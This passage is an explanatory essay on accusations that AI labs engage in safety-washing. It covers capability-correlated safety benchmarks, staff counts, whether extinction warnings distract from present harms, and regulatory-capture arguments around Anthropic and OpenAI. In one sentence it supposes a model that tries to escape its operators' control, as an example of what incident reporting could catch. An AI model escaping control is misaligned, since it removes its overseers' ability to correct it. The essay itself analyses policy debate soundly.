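# Accusations of safety-washing in AI: who makes them, when they hold, and what false ones cost

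## What is someone claiming when they call AI safety work a sham?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from doing serious harm. These harms range from a chatbot giving bad medical advice to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Some people in the field work at universities and non-profits. Many others work at AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Several of these companies sell the technology they warn about, so it is not surprising that people suspect their safety work serves some other end.

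The usual name for the suspected sham is safety-washing, which means presenting oneself or one's work as serving AI safety more than it does, to gain trust, money or freedom from rules. The word copies greenwashing, which the American environmentalist Jay Westerveld coined in 1986 for companies that present themselves as greener than they are. *Safetywashing*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, proposed the AI version. Its main example of greenwashing is a two-acre butterfly preserve in California. The oil company Chevron maintains the preserve cheaply and, by the post's account, has spent many millions advertising it on television. A commenter replied that people in AI ethics were already using the term "safety-washing" in 2018.

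Safety-washing also inherits a good deal from ethics-washing, which *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021) defines as taking up the language of ethics to reduce public scrutiny and avoid regulations that would demand real concessions. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), a case study of OpenAI, draws the line between ethics as a reputational asset and ethics as a binding constraint. One can ask the same of a safety policy: has it ever stopped the company from doing something it wanted to do? (AI washing, despite the name, is mostly a different thing, namely exaggerating how much AI a product contains. The two overlap in what Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, calls "ethics/trustwashing", where a firm publishes an AI ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it.)

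### Four claims in one accusation

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, found his proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its own models. Anyone who goes on to answer the question in that title with a plain yes has claimed four things:

1. The work does little for safety.
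2. The people behind it know this, or do not care.
3. They gain by it.
4. The audience should therefore discount what they say.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. Technical study can show whether the work does any good, and company accounts can show who profits. It is much harder to establish what people believed, but a criticism becomes an accusation of dishonesty only when it includes a claim about their beliefs.

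A hypothetical case shows how some of these claims can be true while others are false. Maya, a researcher, spends two years building a test of whether chatbots tell the truth, convinced that it will help labs make honest models. A lab pays for the work and uses its scores in publicity. Then somebody shows that bigger models score higher whether or not anyone has tried to make them more honest. Maya's work did little for safety and she gained by it, but she was sincere. The audience should stop trusting the score but has no reason yet to stop trusting Maya. If the lab's staff knew about the effect of size when they publicized the scores, they were safety-washing, and they used her sincere work to do it.

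The reverse also happens. A company might hire an excellent security team only to satisfy its insurers, and the security would be just as good. The LessWrong post makes a similar point about hotel signs that ask guests to reuse their towels. Its author guesses that the signs do slightly more good than harm, and is sure that some people who put them up "earnestly care".

Benefiting from a safety claim is also different from making it insincerely. Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, told Tom's Hardware in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that he thinks many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held". He also thinks that cheaper rivals are catching up with the American labs, and that safety rules might ease this commercial problem. The two views are consistent, because people often believe what it suits them to believe.

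Accusers tend to have evidence for one or two of the claims and assume the rest. The LessWrong post's example of safety-washing in AI is a company that described its plan as the "safest path to general intelligence". In a footnote, the author admits to having spoken to nobody there and knowing only the company's website. A website may be enough for a guess about whether the plan helps, but it gives very little evidence about whether the founders believed in it.

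### Pretending to be careful, and inflating the danger

People use "sham" for two different charges. One is false carefulness, which means that a lab takes fewer precautions than it claims to. The other is danger inflation, which means that someone overstates AI's dangers for profit, attention or influence.

Anthropic faced both within about three months. In August 2026 the investor David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, repeated his claim that Amodei was seeking regulatory capture, or regulation steered to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, rather than the public. Sacks says Anthropic uses fear of AI to win rules that only Anthropic could easily meet, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. In November, the day before the company's shares began trading, critics published what they called the MisAnthropic statement.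 It says that Anthropic has undercut its own safety pledges and "is not a safe AI company", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that led the statement, reports its own count of more than 1,000 signatories in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

A lab can both exaggerate the danger and pretend to be careful, if the charges concern what the lab says and does. For example, a lab might put the chance of a disaster at 20 per cent when the real figure is 5, and announce that its precautions have removed most of the risk when they have removed almost none.

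The charges contradict each other once they become claims about what the lab's leaders believe. One is that the leaders don't believe their own warnings and use them as a sales pitch. The other is that they believe the warnings and build the system anyway. Both can't be true of the same person about the same danger at the same time, so evidence for one tends to count against the other. For example, a private memo full of dread would be strong evidence against the first charge, but would make the second much more serious.

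Most accusers never have to choose between charging a lab with recklessness and charging it with hypocrisy. The MisAnthropic statement observes that Anthropic warns of recursively self-improving AI (systems that build their own successors) "yet races to build it first". Someone who thinks the danger is real can read that as recklessness, and someone who thinks it is overblown can read it as hypocrisy. This may help explain why, as Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* notes, both advocates of slower AI development and supporters of faster progress backed the campaign. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes both charges within a few lines of *No, Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI development*. He calls the company's talk of a possible pause "cost-free" rhetoric, timed for the share sale. Then he imagines investors who hear that a lab is about to create something that may destroy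 humanity and can't wait to buy a piece of it.

### Why the charge is hard to check

Greenwashing can be hard to judge, but an inspector can measure a company's carbon emissions and compare them with its advertisements. AI safety has no equivalent measure, because researchers disagree about the right approach. Some count making a chatbot less biased as safety work, while others think this has almost nothing to do with the dangers that matter. A critic who says that a project does little for safety may therefore mean only that they would have chosen a different approach. Accusing the project of safety-washing then becomes a way to win a technical argument by attacking the other side's character.

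Andrew Strait, who recently left the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, pointed out in the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) that AI has no universal standards for safety testing like those for restaurants and aviation. Outsiders also know far less about a lab's systems than its staff do.

In *Safetywashing*, a paper that shares its title with the LessWrong post, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the most careful attempt to quantify part of the problem. They asked whether benchmarks (standard tests) that researchers present as measures of safety in fact measure a model's general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics and medicine. Each model's capability score was its position on the single dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted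 for about 71 per cent of the variation in those results. They then checked how closely the models' ranking by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark.

The correlation was 78.7 per cent for MT-Bench, a conversation test that people use to measure how well a model fits human preferences, and 62.1 per cent for Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. Ordinary capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5 per cent on average, so these two "alignment" measures look much like capability tests. A lab could raise its score simply by training a bigger model and then announce progress on safety, which is the same problem as Maya's.

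However, the result is evidence only about whether the work helps. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" more broadly than the sense defined above, to cover research that people misconstrue as safety work, whether or not anyone meant to mislead. They also caution that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good. The models are from 2024 or earlier, so the method is more useful today than the exact figures.

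Counting staff is a cruder approach. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reports an estimate by Glass.ai, a London firm that searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. The firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or roughly 3 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees. Three of the labs said the count was too low, but none of them would supply a better one. Anthropic objected that safety work is spread across all its key teams rather than confined to one department. That could well be true, but a company with few safety staff would give the same answer, and outsiders cannot tell the two cases apart without the labs' own figures.

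Some of the disagreement is about which standard to use, since a company can be ahead of all its rivals and still fall well short of what the danger calls for. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that Anthropic has answered its critics by claiming "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". The July 2026 AI Safety Index, from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, gives some support to both sides. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), its reviewers ranked Anthropic first but gave it a C+.

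Checking a company's statements against its conduct is easier, because it requires no agreed theory of safety. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safety measures were inadequate, and anyone can compare the old policy with the new one. Courts and outside evaluators can investigate further. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) describes a suit in which eight American state attorneys general allege that OpenAI deceived consumers about the safety of ChatGPT. Their case depends on what the company said about its product, and no court has tested it yet. Neely also describes Anthropic's agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Six METR staff now work close to Anthropic's own risk teams, and METR will publish assessments that Anthropic cannot veto, though it can demand redactions in categories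 fixed beforehand.

### Two kinds of mistake, two kinds of evidence

Because these checks are so weak, people will sometimes judge wrongly, in either direction. A false positive is a sincere person, act or piece of work that someone judges to be safety-washing. Maya would have been a false positive for anyone who called her a fraud, even though their criticism of her test was correct.

A false negative is safety-washing that people accept as sincere. For example, an investor might trust a lab because it has a safety team, without knowing that the lab never listens to that team.

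Reflexive cynicism is the habit of assuming bad faith behind every safety claim, whatever the evidence. It is the surest way to avoid false negatives (shams accepted as sincere work), but it produces false positives (sincere work dismissed as a sham). *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2022) describes a similar attitude in the older debate about ethics-washing. It calls the tendency to trivialise ethics and moral philosophy altogether "ethics bashing", and argues that this reduces ethics to a mere instrument, just as ethics-washing does.

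In game theory, cheap talk is a statement that is equally easy to make whether or not the speaker means it. "Safety is our top priority" is cheap talk. It may be true, but a listener cannot learn much from it, because an insincere company would say it too.

A costly signal is an act that shows sincerity because an insincere actor would lose too much by imitating it. A long warranty is an example because a maker of shoddy goods would go broke paying for repairs. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI and counts pledges as credible when whoever makes them would lose political standing, reputation or money by backing down.

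In practice, the value of the signal depends on how easily somebody could fake it, which *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls its "fakeability". Cost alone does not settle this, because a sacrifice that a company had to make anyway reveals little about what it cares about. Amodei has defended Anthropic with a list of expensive decisions, including delaying a model called Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these cost the company a lot, but thinks that other considerations forced it to make several of them.

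### Who accuses whom

In March 2023, over 1,100 people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reports that critics called the letter's focus on existential risk a diversion from the real problems of existing systems. Competitors make accusations too. In an interview for *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI, Anthropic are lying about safety* (VandeHei, 2026), Uljan Sharka, the head of the AI company Domyn, spoke of "a big lie". The last column of the table lists the evidence that would help most in deciding each dispute. When the accusation is about motive, only records of what people said in private would come close to settling it.

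| Who accuses | Whom | Of what | What evidence would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics researchers | People who warn of human extinction | Drawing attention away from harm that AI does now | Whether money, press coverage and laws aimed at present harms shrank as the warnings spread |
| David Sacks and other opponents of AI rules | Anthropic | Inflating the danger to win rules that hold back competitors | Which firms the proposed rules bind and which they exempt; what the company asked lawmakers for in private |
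| Signatories of the MisAnthropic statement | Anthropic | Pretending to be careful | Its promises set beside its conduct; reports by evaluators whom it cannot veto |
| Uljan Sharka of Domyn | OpenAI and Anthropic | Lying about safety | Internal records of what their leaders believed; the same tests run on every company's models |
| Eight state attorneys general | OpenAI | Misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety | What its staff knew when the company made its claims |

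## Does talk of human extinction distract from the harm AI does now?

AI ethics researchers study the harm AI systems already do. For example, hiring software may reject qualified women, and companies may train image generators on artists' work without paying the artists. Several of the field's best-known researchers think warnings of human extinction draw attention away from this harm, which benefits the companies responsible. They said so in the spring of 2023, in reply to two public statements.

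The first was the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, which asked for a pause on any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models (the technology behind chatbots). Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote that paper, answered three days later in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded.

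They accused the signatories of "fearmongering and AI hype" about imaginary digital minds. Meanwhile, they wrote, companies were exploiting workers, taking other people's data, filling the world with synthetic media and concentrating power. They blamed longtermism, the view that protecting people in the far future is among the most important things to do today. Accountability, in their view, lies "not with the artifacts but with their builders". They wanted laws requiring companies to document their training data, and a say for the people AI affects most, such as gig workers and those traumatised by filtering chatbots' output.

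The two sides were closer than the tone of the reply suggests. Gebru and her co-authors endorsed several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarks for telling real media from synthetic, though two sentences later they listed synthetic media among the harms the letter did not address. They objected mostly to the letter's priorities. As Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*), "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." She also thought the letter's account of AI served the institute's supporters. The institute's largest listed donor in 2021 was Elon Musk's foundation, which gave about €3.5 million, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

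At the end of May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". This time the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, along with many academics, so critics could point to people who were warning about a product while selling it. An editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public judges risk, criticizes that editorial. An opinion writer in Undark asked "why Dr. Frankenstein is holding the pitchfork", and suggested that warning of a hypothetical threat costs AI's builders much less than dealing with present harm.

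### Criti-hype, from 2021 to 2026

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, had already named this "criti-hype", meaning criticism or warning that advertises a technology by accepting its makers' claims about its power. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on regulating what it calls "Impossible AI", gives an example. The American senator Jeff Merkley worried that governments could use emotion-recognition software to pick out dissidents in a crowd with great accuracy. By saying so, he supported the makers' claim that their software can read emotions at all, which could help them sell it to employers and police forces.

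Merkley had nothing to sell, so criti-hype in this sense is a mistake that a sincere critic can make. The term became an accusation once people applied it to the companies themselves. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which introduces a podcast with Vinsel, describes technological doom as what people tell you "when they're selling something".

The charge returned in force in the autumn of 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic warning that AI could kill everyone. In an essay for Prospect, Philip Ball complains that journalists hardly asked where such claims came from, because they assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. He quotes Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", with reporters listening credulously to industry insiders, both optimists and pessimists, while ignoring outside critics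 or labelling them sceptics. Ball also thinks that the industry's boosters and doomers differ less than they seem to, because both proclaim the technology's power.

Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article for the campaign group Pull the Plug, more bluntly defines criti-hype as "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". But he also says that the existential threat is "very real", if not apocalyptic, and mentions rogue AI that builds bioweapons or attacks critical infrastructure. He complains that repeated exaggeration has left the public unable to tell which warnings to believe. This worry differs from distraction because it means that warnings of catastrophe also make one another less credible.

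His evidence for the exaggeration is mixed. Bill Gates's prediction that spam would disappear by 2006, Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse and Musk's trip to Mars are all failed promises. They give reason to distrust technology executives' forecasts in general, but they don't show that executives overstate danger.

### Three claims to test

The charge contains three claims about what warnings of extinction do, and someone could accept any one of them and reject the others.

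- **They draw attention away from present harms.** This would be true if public concern, news coverage and lawmaking about present harms fell below what they would otherwise have been. It would be false if these held steady or rose because of the warnings.
- **They advertise the product.** This would be true if people who hear the warnings think more highly of AI's abilities and then buy it or invest in it. If they become less willing to do so, the claim is false.
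- **They move money and authority to the people who build AI.** To confirm this, one would look for grants, expert appointments and invitations to testify that moved from independent critics to labs and their allies. Evidence that critics had gained ground because of the warnings would count against it.

Each claim is about cause and effect, which many critics overlook. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) divide the argument in a similar way in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They ask whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it hinders work on present harms. These are good questions, though the paper comes partly from one side of the dispute, since Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

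### Do the warnings make people care less about present harm?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction draws the public's attention away from the harm AI does now. They recruited 10,800 people online for three studies between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

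One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

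If warnings of extinction distract people from present harms, those who read them should rate those harms lower than those who read nothing. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed the ratings. The adjusted P-value accounts for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested, and researchers usually treat an effect as real only when this value is below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P-value |
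|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

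Only one of these results suggests distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk expected immediate harms to matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the third study did not reproduce it. But the third study was not an exact repeat. It had no British participants, and people rated every statement instead of one chosen at random from each category. Its margin of error also includes a fall of up to about 0.2 points. A large distraction effect of this kind looks unlikely, but a small one is possible.

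In the first study, warnings of catastrophe made people slightly more inclined to think AI capable of immediate harm. This result fits the view in the title of a LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. However, the post concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is too strong. Hoes herself told the University of Zurich only that discussing long-term risks does "not automatically" make people less alert to present problems.

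Her wording is preferable for two reasons. Participants read five headlines once, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage. The ratings also did not force anyone to choose between the risks, so somebody who had just read about killer AI could rate both bias and extinction an eight.

Legislators, funders and editors do have to choose. A committee that spends its only hearing of the month on extinction can't spend it on hiring software, and foundations and newspapers also have limited money and front-page space to allocate. A survey of the public can't show how these institutions choose. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026), a review, still treats the matter as contested. It accepts that Hoes and Gilardi's result weighs against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but considers the questions of agenda-setting, funding, expertise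 and regulatory attention open.

Governments' actions after the 2023 statements don't settle the matter. President Biden's executive order on AI, in October of that year, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the charge. But at the AI Safety Summit in Britain a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee warned that apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though the committee did not rule out catastrophe. So at least some legislators had heard the ethics researchers' objection and agreed with it.

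None of this shows what governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 increased interest in every kind of AI risk at about the same time as the extinction warnings, so a rise in laws against present harms might have been larger without the warnings. A better test would compare legislatures or newsrooms that heard different amounts about extinction but were otherwise similar.

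### Do they advertise the product?

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments give the criti-hype claim more support than the claim that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. People who read about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing it, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. That is the first step in criti-hype, in which a warning convinces people that the technology is powerful.

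It is much less certain that warnings of extinction attract customers and investors. The belief that a product is deadly gives people no obvious reason to buy it, although an investor may reason that anything so dangerous must also be valuable. Swoboda and colleagues note that investment in generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they find no evidence that talk of existential risk caused the increase. They think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it attracted the investors and also made people worry about where the technology was heading. This seems to me the right explanation for the boom, but the warnings could still have contributed to a smaller extent.

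Criti-hype also requires false claims about what the technology can do. Merkley's warning was free advertising for something that did not work. If AI can help someone attack critical infrastructure, as Jones believes, a warning about it is accurate, even if it also impresses investors. To show that a warning is hype, a critic therefore needs technical evidence that it overstates what the particular system can do, not just evidence that it is good publicity.

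### Do they move money and authority to AI's builders?

Few funding figures are available, and they cover only one side. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after both public statements, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years. Its grants to DAIR rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

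So the warnings did not cause an immediate collapse in funding for their critics. But foundations often plan grants many months ahead, and a field can receive more money while its share of the total shrinks. A proper test of the claim would track spending on both kinds of work over several years and separate grants to independent researchers from the labs' own budgets.

Authority is harder to measure. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) studied 75 safety documents from three chatbot companies. It found that the companies spread responsibility among themselves, their users and governments while leaving it unclear who would answer for a failure. They also presented risk as urgent and expansive, and themselves as the people to manage it, through internal committees and selective calls for regulation. This matches what Bender says about expertise. However, a close reading of company documents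 can show how companies want to be seen, but not whether legislators or journalists deferred to them as a result.

There are firmer numbers on a slightly different question, which is how often safety and ethics researchers work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorting them by keyword and mapping who had written with whom. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same category.

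The separation is real but easy to exaggerate. About 51 per cent of those authors counted as "mixed" because their papers matched keywords from both fields, though a single match from the other field was enough. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors lay on 58 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between the two fields. The figure was still 52.9 per cent when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so it is weak evidence of a dangerous dependence on a few people. A clearer sign of distance is that 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels.

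Roytburg and Miller counted co-authorship but not citations, so researchers in the two fields may read each other's work more than they write together. The divide also doesn't show that one side is taking resources from the other. The conferences published almost equal numbers of papers purely on ethics (2,959) and purely on safety (2,874), and much of that safety work concerns ordinary reliability rather than extinction. The divide might still matter for who is treated as an authority. If a government asks only safety researchers for advice, few of its advisers will have worked closely with anyone who studies discrimination.

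### Does it matter whether the warnings are sincere?

People who warn of extinction often reply that they have no commercial motive. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could criticise the technology freely. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and civil society figures signed the extinction statement alongside the executives. Gebru and her co-authors had anticipated part of this reply in their own statement, which described academics enjoying the AI boom as "largely financially beholden to Silicon Valley". That may be true of many, but a claim about a whole profession would need checking for any particular signatory.

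People on both sides also have commercial interests in the debate. As Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg argued that speculation about the future should not crowd out present problems. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, has also criticised the focus on existential risk. A company that wants to release powerful models without new restrictions has an obvious use for the argument that talk of extinction is a distraction. If profiting from an argument were enough to discredit it, that argument would fail along with the warnings about extinction.

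The ethics researchers have a better answer, which is that it doesn't matter whether the speakers are sincere. If talk of extinction leads a government to neglect people whom an algorithm has wrongly denied benefits, the speakers' sincerity doesn't help those people. Ball comes close to saying this. He thinks technology leaders have promoted the myth of their own genius so successfully that they "now seem to believe this myth themselves". Jack Stilgoe, an expert on science policy whom Ball quotes, argues without assuming bad faith that by building rules around a fantasy, "we lose sight of where the real power lies".

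In this form the charge is no longer an accusation of safety-washing, because it doesn't claim that anyone is pretending. It is also fairer to people like Hinton. But it depends entirely on the effects of the warnings, which nobody has measured well outside surveys of the public. Gebru has also made the charge about motive. At a conference in June 2023, as Swoboda and colleagues recount, she called the existential threat a diversion tactic by people who were investing heavily in AI companies.

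Some policies would help with both kinds of harm, whatever anyone's motives. A law that required labs to report serious incidents and let independent auditors inspect their models could reveal both a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice and a model that tries to escape its operators' control. Roytburg and Miller see a similar overlap in research, where the tools that safety researchers build to look inside a model could also help ethics researchers find out why it discriminates.

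With other policies, regulators have to choose which harm to address. A pause on training models larger than GPT-4 would not help someone whom a much smaller hiring program rejected last week, and auditing that program would not reduce the risk from a future model that nobody can control. Which deserves more of a regulator's time depends partly on how likely the catastrophe is. If the chance is negligible, time spent on it is wasted. If it is anywhere near the 10 per cent that some researchers give for the next decade, a regulator who ignored it to concentrate on hiring software would be distracted from the more serious risk.

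## Is the call for AI safety rules a bid for regulatory capture?

Ethics researchers fear that talk of extinction will crowd out rules against present harms. Accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most rules that would slow it, fear that such talk will lead to too many rules. They often add that the biggest labs want those rules, because a large company can afford to follow rules that would put a small one out of business. If they are right, a lab that asks Congress to regulate it is safety-washing, since it presents a plan to get rid of competitors as a public service.

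This accusation is easier to test than most accusations about motive because it can be checked against which bills the labs support, whom those bills exempt, and what a lab asks of lawmakers in private. A leak in October 2026 provided unusually good evidence about private requests.

### How a rule can help the companies it binds

The economist George Stigler set out the theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually seek regulation and shape it to their own advantage, though people tend to assume that governments force it on them. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, the American airline regulator, which had not let any new trunk airline start up since its creation in 1938. Voters put up with such rules, he explained, because a passenger who loses a few dollars on each ticket has little reason even to find out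 that a rule exists, while an airline that stands to gain millions from it will hire lobbyists to get it.

In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained why such rules can also attract honest support. His example was laws that ban Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists support these laws because they sincerely believe Sunday drinking is wrong, while bootleggers support them because they close legal competitors for a day every week. The two groups don't need to meet in secret to form what Yandle called a coalition of bootleggers and Baptists.

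The bootleggers' influence is easiest to see in how a rule is written. Yandle pointed to the American clean-air law of 1977, which in effect made all new power stations install scrubbers, expensive devices that remove sulphur from smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. The law had a real environmental purpose, but Congress could have achieved it by limiting the sulphur that new stations emitted. Because of the scrubber requirement, mines in the western states, which sold the cleaner coal, lost their advantage over mines in the east.

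People who suspect regulatory capture in AI usually point to the fixed cost of compliance. Suppose a law requires every developer to write a safety plan, hire auditors and report incidents, and that complying costs each developer $2 million a year, regardless of size. The table shows what share of revenue three imaginary companies would pay, with and without an exemption for companies that earn less than $500 million.

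| Annual revenue | Share of revenue, no exemption | Share of revenue, with exemption |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 0 |
| $600 million | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| $50 billion | 0.004% | 0.004% |

Without the exemption, the startup would pay 5,000 times as large a share of its revenue as the giant. It might have to close, and the giant could consider $2 million a very low price for having one fewer competitor. With the exemption, only the giant pays, and no covered company pays more than 0.4 per cent of its revenue.

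An exemption like this answers most of the argument about startups, but a later legislature could lower the threshold. A startup might also depend on an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to download and run. Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls, so it can comply fairly easily with a duty to be able to shut a model down. The developer of an open-weight model can't recall the copies that people have already downloaded. If that developer stops publishing models because of the duty, the startup suffers even though the law exempts it.

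### From Andreessen's bootleggers to Sacks's "go ahead"

The charge had an obvious target in May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Licensing is the kind of rule Stigler warned about, because whoever grants licences can refuse them to newcomers. Altman did say that the rules should not hold back small companies or open-source developers. A month later the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI startups, borrowed Yandle's terms in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He used "Baptists" for people who truly believed that AI was dangerous and "bootleggers" for chief executives who would make more money if regulation protected them from startups and open-source competition. He expected these executives to get the cartel they wanted.

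That October, Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stoking fear of extinction because they didn't want to compete with open-source AI. Geoffrey Hinton called this a conspiracy theory and pointed to his own departure from Google as evidence against it. Ng answered that he didn't doubt Hinton's sincerity, but thought the fear was exaggerated and was helping to promote licensing rules that would crush open source.

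Hinton's reply defends his own motives well, but it doesn't refute Ng. In Yandle's terms Hinton is a Baptist, but other supporters of the same rules could still be bootleggers. Ng also needed evidence about particular companies. The best he could have cited was Altman's licensing proposal, but *Time* had reported in June that OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the European Union's AI law while publicly calling for regulation. A company that wanted strict rules to keep out competitors would have had no reason to lobby for weaker ones.

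The charge more or less became government policy in 2025. In February Vice-President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that when a huge incumbent asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the incumbent. In October David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a rush of state laws that he said hurt startups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that harming startups would make no sense because Anthropic sells its models to them, and that the California law it had endorsed exempted companies with revenue below $500 million.

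The second answer, the exemption, is stronger than the first. A company can profit from startups that buy its models and still want fewer startups that build their own. But a bill designed to crush small developers would not have exempted them.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its Claude model to automate much of an espionage campaign, and Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that he was being played by people who used dubious studies to scare everyone so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. The exemption for small companies doesn't answer this version of the accusation. But the accusation holds only if open-weight developers can't meet the proposed rules, and the transparency laws Anthropic was supporting at the time mainly required developers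 to publish safety plans and report incidents, which open-weight developers can also do.

When Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to pace itself, Sacks in effect told him to go ahead and slow Anthropic down. Nothing prevents Anthropic from doing that, the argument goes, so a request for rules that slow everyone looks like an attempt to slow competitors. The usual answer is that one lab's restraint achieves little if the others carry on and take its customers. That is a real problem, but it doesn't excuse doing nothing, because a lab can at least take steps that delay it by a few weeks.

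Anthropic has since taken one such step. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on Amodei's latest proposals, notes that the company moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company said it did so to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and improve its alignment. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay would have happened anyway.

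### Did the labs support strict rules?

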